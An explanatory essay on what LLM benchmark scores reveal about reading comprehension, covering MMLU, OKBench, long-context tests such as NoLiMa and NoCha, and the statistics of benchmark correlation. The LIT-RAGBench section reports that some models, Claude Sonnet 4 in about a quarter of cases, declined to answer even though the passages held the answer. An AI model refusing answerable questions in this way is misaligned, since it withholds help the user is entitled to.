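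OLMo 2's 12.5% is below the 50% expected from guessing on yes/no questions. The score can be this low because questions the model answered correctly without the passage were removed. On the remaining questions, its earlier answer had been either wrong or "unanswerable", a reply that the prompt allowed, so a model that ignored the passage and repeated that answer would score 0%. The low score therefore suggests that OLMo 2 got little help from unfamiliar passages or often declined to answer, rather than that it systematically reversed their meaning. The score may also rest on very few questions, since one right answer in eight is 12.5%. The broad decline across models and tests is stronger evidence than any single band.

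If the leading models behave the same way, their scores on Wikipedia passages overstate how well they will read a new policy paper. Outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment on those models because it requires access to their training data. The models that Wu and colleagues tested were weak even by 2025 standards, so the size of the effect may be quite different today.

### Why 61% on BoolQ can mean nothing

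Wu and colleagues also reported how often four of the OLMo models answered correctly without the passage.

| Test | Correct without the passage |
|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (answerable questions only) | 2.4% to 5.8% |
| HotpotQA | 2.8% to 9.3% |
| BoolQ | 36% to 61% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 52% to 56% |

The models seemed to know hardly any of SQuAD's answers already. On BoolQ, about 62% of the answers are "yes", and the best of the four models did no better than it would have by answering "yes" every time. The models' scores of about half on BoolQ therefore do little to show that they already knew the answers. The lowest score, 36%, is below the 50% expected from random guessing, probably because that model often replied "unanswerable". The same reply explains the high scores on SQuAD 2.0, where it is correct for about half of the questions.

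Though small, the SQuAD 1.1 figures are better evidence of prior knowledge, because blind guessing almost never produces the right phrase. They may also understate that knowledge. For example, one question is about which Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty, and nobody can tell which university it refers to without the paragraph.

The same baseline of 62.3% changes the meaning of a BoolQ score when the passage is supplied. The usual correction for guessing can be applied with this baseline in place of the chance level. The correction lowers the score of the best system that Clark and colleagues tested in 2019 from 80.4% to 48%, and the human score from 90% to 73%.

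### Questions about yesterday's news

A more direct way to prevent recall is to use events that happened after the model's training. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collects news articles from the previous 24 hours and has GPT-4.1 write four-option questions about them, then check the questions and discard unclear ones. A run on 22 March 2025 produced 2,350 questions for about four dollars. In an example from that February, the question is what percentage of GDP the British prime minister has announced for defence, and the options are 2.3%, 3%, 2.5% (the correct answer) and 7%.

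Four doctoral students each tried 25 questions before reading the articles and got 10 of the 100 right. That is below the 25 expected from guessing because they could also choose "I do not know". After reading the articles, they got all 100 right.

The models had more prior knowledge. The table compares the accuracy of five of them, in per cent, with their scores on the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro.

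| Model | MMLU-Pro | OKBench without the article | OKBench with the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.6 | 26.6 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32.4 | 41.7 | 90.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.6 | 44.2 | 94.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.9 | 57.2 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.1 | 56.3 | 96.5 |

GPT-4o had the highest score without the article, 60.0%, and reached 96.6% with it. Some of the questions were about stories that had been in the news for months, and others were not about news at all, such as one about when the boxer George Foreman was born. Human reviewers judged only 66% of 200 questions from a later batch to be both clear and fresh. The answer options may also have raised scores without the article, as they do on other multiple-choice tests.

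The difference between the two scores still gives the minimum share of questions on which the article turned a wrong answer into a right one. That minimum is 36.6% for GPT-4o and 90% for the students.

The larger Qwen model scored more than twice as high as the smaller one on MMLU-Pro, but only six points higher on OKBench when both were given the article. A model can therefore know much less than another and still be nearly as good at finding a fact in a news story. The six-point gap still matters, because both scores were near the top of the scale and the smaller model made nearly three times as many errors. With the article supplied, OKBench was already too easy in 2025 to show much difference between strong models.

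### What a good score on a short passage shows

If a passage is new to a model, and the model does badly without it but scores far above the baseline with it, the best explanation is that the model took information from the text and used it to answer. OKBench comes close to meeting these conditions for many of its questions, and modest models from early 2025 passed. This is much better evidence of reading than any MMLU score. It supports the specific claim that a model can find a stated fact in a short article it has never seen.

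The claim is narrow partly because every OKBench answer has to be a specific item taken word for word from the article, such as a name, date or number. The defence question doesn't cover when spending will reach 2.5% or whether the commitment has conditions. BoolQ and DROP test more inference, SQuAD 2.0 tests whether a system detects missing information, and some RACE questions test whether it can identify an author's attitude. A good result on one of these abilities doesn't guarantee good results on the others. In tests by Eltahir and colleagues, for example, Gemini 3.8 Flash did very well on long passages but sometimes failed to detect that the correct option was missing.

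A test can also measure less than its name suggests. Jain, Hollander and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models for Estimating the Reading Comprehension Question Difficulty*, gave two OpenAI models a reading assessment that 2,142 learners had taken. GPT-4o averaged 98.8% and o1 99.1%, compared with 87.6% for the learners. But the questions tested word recognition, vocabulary, word forms and sentence comprehension. None of the five subtests required a reader to follow an argument through a long passage.

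The passages in reading-comprehension tests are short, averaging about 320 words in RACE and about 200 in DROP, and a reader often needs only part of the passage to answer a question. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) uses the term "partial comprehension" for cases in which a small part of the text, sometimes just the first sentence, is enough to find the answer. A ninety-page policy paper with 400 words a page has 36,000 words, over a hundred times as many as the average RACE passage. A condition on page 70 of such a paper may change the meaning of a promise on page 3.

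The questions also show the model which information matters. If an official asks whether councils need Treasury approval before they receive money from a fund, the model only has to find the relevant sentence, but if the official asks for a two-page summary, it has to recognise without a prompt that the approval is important enough to include. None of these five tests requires a model to choose what to include in a summary.

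## Whether a high score predicts good reading on other tasks

A test score can predict an ability that the test doesn't measure directly. Employers hire graduates partly on exam results in subjects unrelated to the job, which works as long as people who do well in the exams also tend to do the job well. MMLU contains no ninety-page documents, and passage tests mostly use short ones, but the official could use an MMLU score in the same way if models that do well on MMLU also tend to read well.

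### The case for MMLU as a predictor

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compared MMLU scores with scores on tests of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, and found only positive correlations. For the 19 models with complete results on five of these benchmarks, a single combined score accounted for 90% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

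MMLU scores also correlate with how well models predict text, a task closer to reading. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measured how well 80 models compressed scientific papers and computer code. A model compresses a text to a smaller size when it gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. The rank correlation between MMLU accuracy and compressed size was −0.884, so models with higher MMLU scores usually predicted the text better. A model needs the earlier part of a paper to predict some of the later part, which takes a kind of reading. But it can predict much of the rest from grammar and knowledge of the field.

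Passage tests also give a little evidence that a high score predicts good reading. Li and colleagues tested models on fresh news articles, and five of them, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, ranked in the same order on MMLU-Pro as on questions about articles they had been given. Four of the models that Eltahir and colleagues tested on the long passages in QuALITY also ranked in the same order on MMLU-Pro as on QuALITY. The chance of the two orders matching by luck is 1 in 120 for five models and 1 in 24 for four.

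On this evidence, a model that scores 90% on MMLU is very probably a better reader than one that scores 45%.

### Where the correlation comes from

Most of these studies use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of models on two tests:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Suppose five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on MMLU, and the same models come 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on a reading test. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. That is a high correlation, but the best model on MMLU is not the best reader.

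A correlation also doesn't show that two tests measure the same ability. Among primary-school children, shoe size is correlated with reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Model size can have the same effect as age, since larger language models tend to do better at almost everything. If two tests each have a correlation of 0.8 with model size and have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other will be 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

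The prediction can still be useful for comparing very different models. Shoe size would help someone pick the better reader out of a six-year-old and an eleven-year-old, but not out of two children in the same class. Similarly, scores do not help an official choose between this year's leading models.

Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, looked at release dates instead. The data came from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and covered twelve benchmarks, including tests of academic knowledge, retrieval from long texts, and simulated professional work. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. One general factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and release date for about half of the differences between models on that factor.

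Zhu then held out each of the four benchmarks of professional or multi-step work in turn and tried to predict scores on it from the other eleven. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation. This is the strongest evidence that general test scores predict performance on new tasks. But that average is probably a better predictor than MMLU alone, and three of the eleven benchmarks were of the same kind as the one held out.

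### Separating size from ability

Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the two usual methods of inferring abilities from benchmark scores are both flawed, and proposes a third.

The first way comes from psychology. A latent-factor model assumes that

x = Lf + e,

where x is the list of a language model's benchmark scores, f is its level on a few abilities that nobody can observe directly, and L gives the weight of each ability in each benchmark. The error term e covers whatever is peculiar to one benchmark, such as an awkward answer format. The method looks for whatever best explains the shared variation in scores. With human test-takers that may be an ability, but with language models it may simply be size.

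Kearns finds signs of this in two earlier studies. Burnell and colleagues (2023) extracted three factors from the scores of 29 models. The largest, which they called "comprehension", had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Ilić and Gignac (2024) tried to separate reading and writing from specialist knowledge in the scores of 591 models. They couldn't find an acceptable statistical model that kept these abilities apart, so they used one factor that combined them and another for general ability. However, their tests came mostly from MMLU, so the data included too little reading to identify a separate factor easily.

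The second way comes from computer science, where scaling laws predict a model's performance from its size. Ruan and colleagues (2024) replaced size with a few weighted averages of benchmark scores, chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible. This is equivalent to setting e to zero in the equation above. If an awkward format lowers some models' scores by ten points, the method treats the lost points as missing ability. The first average, which captures the most variation, also tends to be a proxy for model size.

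Kearns's "structured capabilities model" keeps the error term and gives size a place of its own. In the simplest case, with one ability θ,

θ = w log n + ε,

where n is the number of parameters, w is how quickly the ability grows with size, and ε is the part that size doesn't explain. The expected score on a test is then

c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β))),

where c is the chance level, β is the test's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with ability. On a four-option test, a model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 0.25 + 0.75/2, or 62.5%. The curve is S-shaped because scores level off near chance and near 100%.

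Kearns fitted the model to the results of 4,395 open language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult short problems such as spotting sarcasm or keeping track of objects as people swap them. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score expected from each model's size, so size explained some of the agreement but left much of it unexplained. Some of the rest could come from better training data, which parameter count doesn't reflect.

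An ordinary latent-factor model produced one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variation. In the structured model, the three largest factors had 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion created by size, but another result in the thesis makes this doubtful. A version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size gave nearly the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

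Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one task at a time, fitting each method to the lower-scoring 80% of models on that task, and predicting the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for the method of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.56 for model size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. Both did far better than size alone, so a model's scores on some tasks do help predict its score on another. But all 19 tasks were short multiple-choice problems, and none involved a long document.

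### Knowledge, comprehension and summarising

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, come closest to directly comparing knowledge with reading. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. Seventeen tested capabilities, including knowledge, reasoning, comprehension and summarisation. If these are separate abilities, two comprehension tests should rank models more similarly than a comprehension test and a knowledge test do.

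Model rankings from tests in different groups often agreed as well as rankings from tests in the same group. This suggests that a knowledge test such as MMLU may predict how models rank on a comprehension test about as well as another comprehension test would, which gives some support to using MMLU as a proxy.

The exception was summarisation, the task the official cares about. Summarising may require abilities that the other tests leave out, such as choosing what to include, or the difference may come from how researchers mark summaries. Desai and colleagues separately analysed tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, and found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared subject did. One multiple-choice refusal test produced model rankings closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from free-text refusal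 tests.

Individual passage tests also differ in how closely their results match those of other tests. *Benchmark^2* (2026) found a Kendall's τ of 0.85 between DROP and BIG-Bench Hard, which means the two tests put about 92% of pairs of models in the same order if there are no ties. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found strong correlations among most of ten benchmarks, but BoolQ was an exception. The likely reason is noise, since BoolQ questions have only two possible answers.

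A published correlation between MMLU scores and the quality of models' summaries is hard to find. Desai and colleagues averaged their main results by type of ability, so their averages don't show MMLU's correlation separately, but they released their models' scores for others to analyse.

### When scores fail to carry over

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested whether scores on commonsense benchmarks predict performance on other tasks that should need common sense. They ran 23 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on four well-known benchmarks, including HellaSwag, and on versions that other researchers had revised to fix flaws. They then compared the scores with the models' results on eight other tasks, such as recognising sarcasm, choosing a plausible time expression to fill a gap in a dialogue and tracking a character's false beliefs.

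Benchmark scores predicted performance well on two of the eight tasks, the one about false beliefs and one about whether a sequence of physical events is possible. For most of the others, the relationship was weak or inconsistent. One task tested implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without stating. For example, "some councils replied" suggests that others did not. On one of the two scoring measures, models with higher commonsense scores tended to do worse on this task.

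Picking the top models on a benchmark would have been a poor way to find the best models for a task. Gevers and Daelemans compared the three best models on a benchmark with the three best on a task by dividing the number of models on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists with one model in common score 1/5, or 0.2. The average score was never above 0.25, and a model's rank on the benchmark differed from its rank on the task by six places on average.

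They also gave the models questions on abstract algebra, formal logic and college mathematics from MMLU-Redux, the corrected sample of MMLU. Scores on these questions predicted results on the false-belief task too. Algebra has little to do with what a character in a story believes, so the most likely explanation is that stronger models do better at both. After Gevers and Daelemans adjusted for model size, model family and results on tests unrelated to common sense, no correlation between a commonsense benchmark and a task remained statistically significant. But they tested only 23 models, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Several of the tasks also had very few questions, one of them just 31.

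Removing flaws from the benchmarks didn't make them better predictors. Most revised versions ranked the models much as the originals had. The exception was a reworded version of WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, which was a worse predictor than the original. Its correlation with the false-belief task was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original.

Two tests that appear to cover the same subject can also rank models differently. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches about 70,000 benchmark questions for those relevant to a use someone describes. For several abilities that already had a dedicated benchmark, they used the tool to find other questions and kept the sets that people judged at least partly relevant. They then ranked eight models on each set and on the matching benchmark. For some abilities the two rankings agreed, but for others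 they differed by more than the small number of questions could explain.

Some models that ranked near the top on multiple-choice questions about Hindu deities ranked almost at the bottom on HellaSwag questions that also concerned Hinduism. One HellaSwag item came from an article on how to learn about ancient Hinduism, and choosing the right continuation takes little knowledge of the gods. In much the same way, answering MMLU's economics questions and reading a budget paper are different tasks on the same topic.

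Diddee and colleagues traced the disagreements to differences in format, scoring, what the benchmark's makers meant by the ability, and whether a question required recalling knowledge or applying it. They also found gaps in coverage. When they searched for questions that required writing a function in Python, a language model judged 87% of the results relevant, compared with 10% for Go, another programming language. A high score for "programming" is therefore weak evidence of skill in Go, and a high score for "understanding" may likewise be weak evidence that a model understands types of documents the tests don't include.

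### Comparing only the best models

A correlation across all models can nearly vanish among the leading ones, for the same reason that shoe size is no help within one school class. Suppose the correlation between MMLU and a reading test is r over all models. If someone then compares only models whose MMLU scores have u times the original spread (standard deviation), the new correlation is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

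If both tests are scaled so that the standard deviation over all models is 1, MMLU accounts for r² of the variance in reading scores, and other causes account for the remaining 1 − r². Shrinking the spread of MMLU scores to u times its original size reduces the first part to r²u² and leaves the second unchanged. With r = 0.80 and u = 0.1, the formula gives a correlation of 0.08 / √(0.36 + 0.0064), or 0.13.

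| Spread of MMLU scores compared with all models | Correlation with reading |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.80 |
| Half | 0.55 |
| A quarter | 0.32 |
| A tenth | 0.13 |

The 0.80 is an invented starting point, since nobody seems to have published the real figure. But the leading models could plausibly have a tenth of the spread of all models. If the standard deviation on MMLU is 15 points across all models, it would need to be 1.5 among the leading ones.

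The formula assumes that reading scores rise with MMLU scores in a straight line, that they scatter equally around the line at every level, and that the models were chosen by MMLU score alone. The first two assumptions are doubtful near the top of MMLU, where errors in the answer key account for much of the difference between the best models' scores. The real correlation could therefore be even lower than 0.13.

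If the correlation among leading models is low, a lead of one or two points on MMLU hardly helps to choose between them, though they could all be excellent readers. In the example, if reading scores have a standard deviation of 10 points over all models, they would still have a standard deviation of 6 points among models with identical MMLU scores, because √(1 − 0.64) is 0.6.

Real benchmarks have the same weakness. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) examined five benchmarks question by question and found that each was least informative about the models at the top of its range. On one benchmark, where the models were close in ability, the correlation between raw accuracy and estimated ability was only 0.21. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) describes pairs of models in which each answered at least 171 of 180 questions correctly and the two differed by a single answer.

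### How often benchmark makers check

The people who build a benchmark are best placed to check whether it predicts anything, and the review by Bean and colleagues shows how often they do. The reviewers searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 for terms such as "benchmark" and "language model", which left 2,189. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522. The 29 experts then read those papers, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

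About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring. The reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions (about 37% of all the papers) as contested, meaning the term had several possible definitions or no clear one. Only 35.2% of the papers compared their results with another benchmark of something similar. Knowing whether two tests of "reasoning" agree requires at least this comparison. Although 53.4% offered some evidence of validity, only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

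These percentages are approximate. Most papers had only one expert reviewer, and when a second expert reviewed 46 of them, agreement beyond chance was moderate, at 0.52. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference. But errors of that size would not change the main finding, that most benchmark makers don't compare their test with others of its kind.

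### Three questions about a claim

The Stanford policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking a claim based on a benchmark by asking what exactly someone is claiming, what the benchmark tested, and whether the two match.

They give the example of GPQA, where they say a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that it can answer specialist questions across the sciences needs more evidence, such as tests in other fields and tests without answer options. The score does little to support the claim that the model has general reasoning ability.

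The same questions apply to "This model scores 90% on MMLU, so it understands our reports." Nobody can measure understanding directly, so the first step is to restate the claim as something that can be checked. The official's version might be "When this model summarises one of our reports, it keeps the conditions and reservations that matter." MMLU tested whether the model could pick one of four options, usually with no document to read. The two tasks differ in material, length and what the model has to produce.

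| Claim based on 90% on MMLU | Support |
|---|---|
| It answers most four-option academic questions correctly | Strong |
| It probably reads better than a model that scores 45% | Fair, from correlations across many models |
| It reads better than a rival that scores 88% | Very weak |
| It keeps the conditions when it summarises our reports | None directly |

The official could test the last claim without a benchmark. Staff who know a few past reports well could list the important conditions in each, then check how many appear in the model's summaries.

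## Long documents, inference and applying what was read

A model that summarizes a ninety-page report has to find the conditions stated in it, and so does anyone who checks the summary. In a short news article, a fact and everything that affects it appear within a few hundred words. In a long document, a reader has to find the relevant passages, connect information from distant parts, keep track of definitions and exceptions, and notice when the document doesn't answer the question.

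### One question about a ten-page regulation

Take an invented regulation on holiday lets. Page 2 defines a "small host" as anyone who lets no more than two properties. Page 3 requires every host to pay a £300 fee by 1 June. Page 6 exempts small hosts unless one of their properties is on a protected street. Page 10 lists the protected streets, which include Mill Lane. No page mentions refunds.

A ten-page regulation charges some landlords a fee. Asha lets two flats, one of them on Mill Lane. Does she have to pay the fee, and will she get it back if she stops letting in July? To answer the first question, the reader has to find the fee on page 3, apply the definition on page 2, follow the exemption on page 6 and check the list on page 10, which together show that Asha has to pay. To answer the second, the reader has to know that none of the ten pages covers refunds. A model trained on many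 similar schemes could easily supply a plausible refund rule that isn't in the regulation.

A reader can reach the correct answer without reading carefully. Someone who stops at page 3 will correctly conclude that Asha has to pay, while someone who reads as far as page 6 may wrongly conclude that she doesn't. A tester can identify the reader who stopped at page 3 by asking the same question about a flat on an ordinary street, where the exemption applies.

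### Finding a planted sentence

In the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt introduced in 2023, the tester plants one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. By 2024, strong models passed it reliably. But the question and the sentence usually share words, so a model can succeed by matching those words.

In *NOLIMA*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed the words shared by the question and the planted sentence. In one example, the planted sentence states that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and connect that fact to a sentence somewhere in the middle of a long text.

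GPT-4o scored 99.3% when the text was short, so it had the knowledge it needed. At 32,000 tokens, or about 25,000 words, it scored 69.7%. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, scored 79.8% at that length and 64.7% at 128,000 tokens. Modarressi and colleagues didn't test people, so there is no human score to compare with these.

Small models still do very badly on NoLiMa. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000. Its score on a more ordinary question-answering task in the same comparison fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%. A tester who used only the ordinary task would think that length had little effect on this model.

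Researchers disagree about the cause. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), in which models had to cite the planted sentence as evidence for their answers, attributes the problem to the search for evidence. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) argues that extra text hurts performance even when the model has found everything it needs. Both explanations could be right, for different tasks. The difference matters in practice because asking a model to quote its evidence would expose a failed search but might not expose a wrong conclusion drawn from the right passage.

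In MRCR, a newer test from OpenAI, the model has to return a particular one of several nearly identical items in a text, such as the fourth of eight poems on one topic. Policy papers can pose a similar problem when they describe several funds, each with its own deadline. According to figures compiled by CodingFleet, a software vendor, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 90.0% on texts of 32,000 to 64,000. A ninety-page paper of 36,000 words falls within the longer range.

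The leading models differ much more on texts approaching a million tokens. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a blog post from March, lists 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. All three developers advertised that their models could accept a million tokens, but the models evidently can't use them equally well.

### Judging claims about whole books

Planted sentences have nothing to do with the text around them, so a model can find them while ignoring nearly everything else. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) wanted questions that depend on the whole text, so they asked people who had recently read a novel to write pairs of claims about it, one true and one false, that differ in a single point. Their test, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs about 67 books that average about 98,600 words. All but four of the books came out in 2023 or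 2024, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

One pair of claims on NoCha's website is about Nusis, a character who examines what looks like a key to a magical portal. The true claim is that she can't work out what type of portal it opens, and the false claim is that she can. The "key" is really a cure for poisoning, so to understand why she fails, the reader has to connect the scene with a fact revealed elsewhere in the story.

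The model judges the two claims separately and gets credit only if it judges both correctly. Guessing therefore scores 25%, and always answering "true" scores zero. This is the same precaution as moving Asha's flat to another street.

GPT-4o did best, judging both claims correctly in 55.8% of pairs. If its errors on the two claims were independent, it judged about 75% of single claims correctly (0.75² ≈ 0.56). Karpinska and colleagues report a human score of 97.4%, but this is the share of single claims on which a new reader of the book agreed with the answer key. If human errors were also independent, people would get about 95% of pairs right, still far more than GPT-4o.

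Models averaged 59.8% on pairs that a reader could settle from one or two sentences and 41.6% on those that required reasoning over the whole book. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 100% on the planted-sentence test but scored 40.2% on NoCha. Models also often gave inaccurate explanations for claims they had judged correctly.

On the pairs that the main models had in common, GPT-4o scored 58.2% with the full text of the book but 51.0% with 50 excerpts that a search program had picked from it. A search program looks for passages that resemble the claim, so it can easily miss a fact that changes the meaning of a scene without mentioning anything in that scene.

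These scores are out of date because developers have replaced every model in the study. Newer tests still use fiction to check more than whether a model can find a planted sentence. In Fiction.liveBench, as Epoch AI describes it, models answer 36 questions about what characters know and when events happen, using versions of 30 online stories. Having to write such questions by hand has kept tests based on novels small, and Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues try to reduce that work in *Too Long, Didn't Model*.

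### Questions across long reports

*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) is closer to office work. Ninety-seven people uploaded documents they had read or used, such as papers, financial reports and user guides, and wrote four-option questions about them. The researchers sent a question back for revision if three fast models all answered it correctly, or if a human reviewer did so within three minutes. They kept 503 questions, on documents with a median length of 54,000 words.

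The reviewers, specialists in relevant fields, scored 53.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7% and GPT-4o 50.1%. With 503 questions, the 95% confidence interval for o1-preview is about ±4.3 points, so its lead over the reviewers could be due to chance.

The human score comes from reviewers who could search the files but were allowed to give up on a question after 15 minutes, and a 54,000-word document takes several hours to read. The rule about three-minute answers also removed questions that people found easy. The score therefore shows how well specialists do under time pressure on questions selected partly because specialists found them hard. An official who has an afternoon to read a single report should do better.

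GPT-4o still scored 33.1% when it answered without the documents. On questions about a single document, the type closest to the official's task, it scored 40.0% without the document and 48.6% with it. Bai and colleagues suspect that models had seen some of these documents in training. The answer options may also have helped, as they do in other multiple-choice tests. Either way, the document added fewer than nine points, so a score of 48.6% is only weak evidence of how well GPT-4o read it.

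Only 41 of the questions concern government reports. Reviewers correctly answered half of the 18 questions about one report, but 22% of the 23 that required several. These groups are too small to rank models, but the results suggest that combining reports is also hard for people with limited time.

### Which gaps have closed

Leading models can now reliably find a single planted sentence in a document of ordinary length. On *LongBench v2*, o1-preview matched specialists working under time pressure in 2024, and models have improved a great deal since.

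Models have also become much better at checking claims against a long text, but they are not yet reliable enough to do it unsupervised. In *VELC-Bench*, an August 2026 test from the analyst firm AIMultiple, Dilmegani had models find figures in long texts and accept or reject claims about them. Claude Fable 5 scored 92%, GPT-5.5 88.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80%. Even the best of these was wrong about once in every twelve or thirteen checks. The task is also simpler than NoCha's, because a figure is usually in one place.

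The published NoLiMa and NoCha results come from models too old to show how large those gaps are now. Chroma's *Context Rot* found that 18 models from 2025 and earlier became less reliable as their input grew, even on tasks as simple as repeating a list of words. Chroma has a commercial interest in that finding because it sells software that selects passages for models, but the 2026 MRCR scores support it. A long paper is still harder for a model than a short one, although the leading models now lose much less accuracy at ninety pages than models did in 2024.

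### Combining passages, reading tables and declining to answer

Many organisations use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program picks passages from a document collection and gives them to the model. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) tested how models use those passages. Its 54 questions, written in Japanese and translated into English, were about invented companies and products, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Each question came with at least eight passages, most of them irrelevant, in random order.

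The questions involve combining sources, reasoning in several steps, matching different wordings, and reading tables. For instance, a model has to work out that a ban on electronic devices covers wireless earphones. Another 54 items repeat the same questions with the relevant passages removed, and six more have contradictory or cut-off evidence. Models were told to say so when they couldn't answer.

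GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 87.2% in both languages. Some of the errors resemble those in the holiday-let example. Asked for the prices of three companies' meeting rooms, a model gave the basic fee for all three, although notes in one company's price list changed the fee. Nearly all models failed when a large table was split across several shuffled passages, and they often declined to answer even though the passages contained all the evidence.

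Other errors have little to do with understanding. A model that answered "500 MB" when the question called for gigabytes got no credit, although 0.5 GB is the same amount.

Declining to answer is useful only when the passages don't provide a reliable answer. The table shows how often five models handled missing or faulty evidence correctly, and how often they declined even though the passages contained the answer. The figures are averages over the two languages.

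| Model | Correct when evidence was missing or faulty | Declined although the answer was there |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.8% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.2% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.7% | 21.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the safest model on questions without an answer, partly because it often declined to answer. Llama 3.1 8B did badly on both counts, so declining often isn't always a sign of good judgement.

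The test is small. Its scores for combining sources are all multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests that only 12 questions tested that skill and that one answer moved the score by about eight points. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones can still fail to notice a missing answer, as Gemini 3.8 Flash sometimes did in tests by Eltahir and colleagues.

### A test of abstract words

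A reader also has to grasp abstract ideas that a text may never name. *LLMs Struggle with Abstract Meaning Comprehension More Than Expected* (Alhazmi and Jiang, 2026) used a 2021 test in which a model reads a news article and fills a gap in a summary of it. One article is about Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe's economic policies, and its summary reads "Abenomics: The ___ and the risks". The options are "chances", "prospective", "security", "objectives" and "threats", and the correct answer is "objectives".

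GPT-4o scored 64.4%. The best general model, Gemma 2 9B, scored 73.6% when given two worked examples. ELECTRA, a much smaller and older language model that the researchers trained on this task, scored about 90%.

The result is weak evidence about current models, which are much stronger. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the study also included GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 20.9%, about what guessing would give. The models had to reply with a single digit, without reasoning first. ELECTRA had also learned from more than 3,000 examples what kind of word the test's makers tended to remove, which can matter more than understanding when several words fit. For example, "The chances and the risks" is a sensible summary of an article about an economic programme, but it would have scored zero.

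### Defining a concept and then using it

A model might correctly explain what the regulation means by "small host" and still put Asha in the wrong category. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines failures of this kind and names them after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, so a few good questions can rule out all the likely misunderstandings. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way. If models misunderstand in other ways, the same questions may not rule out their misunderstandings.

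A keystone is a smallest set of questions about what counts as a valid use of a concept, such that any person who answers them all correctly must also judge every other use correctly. A model has Potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but misjudges some other use of the concept. MMLU's questions come largely from human exams, so even a very high score would be poor evidence of understanding in a model that had many such gaps.

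Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by classifying examples, writing new ones and editing existing ones. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme.

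The paper reports an average "potemkin rate" of 55% for classification, which is double the ordinary error rate. The researchers doubled it so that random guessing, which gets half of the yes/no questions wrong, would score 100%. The table gives the ordinary error rates.

| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
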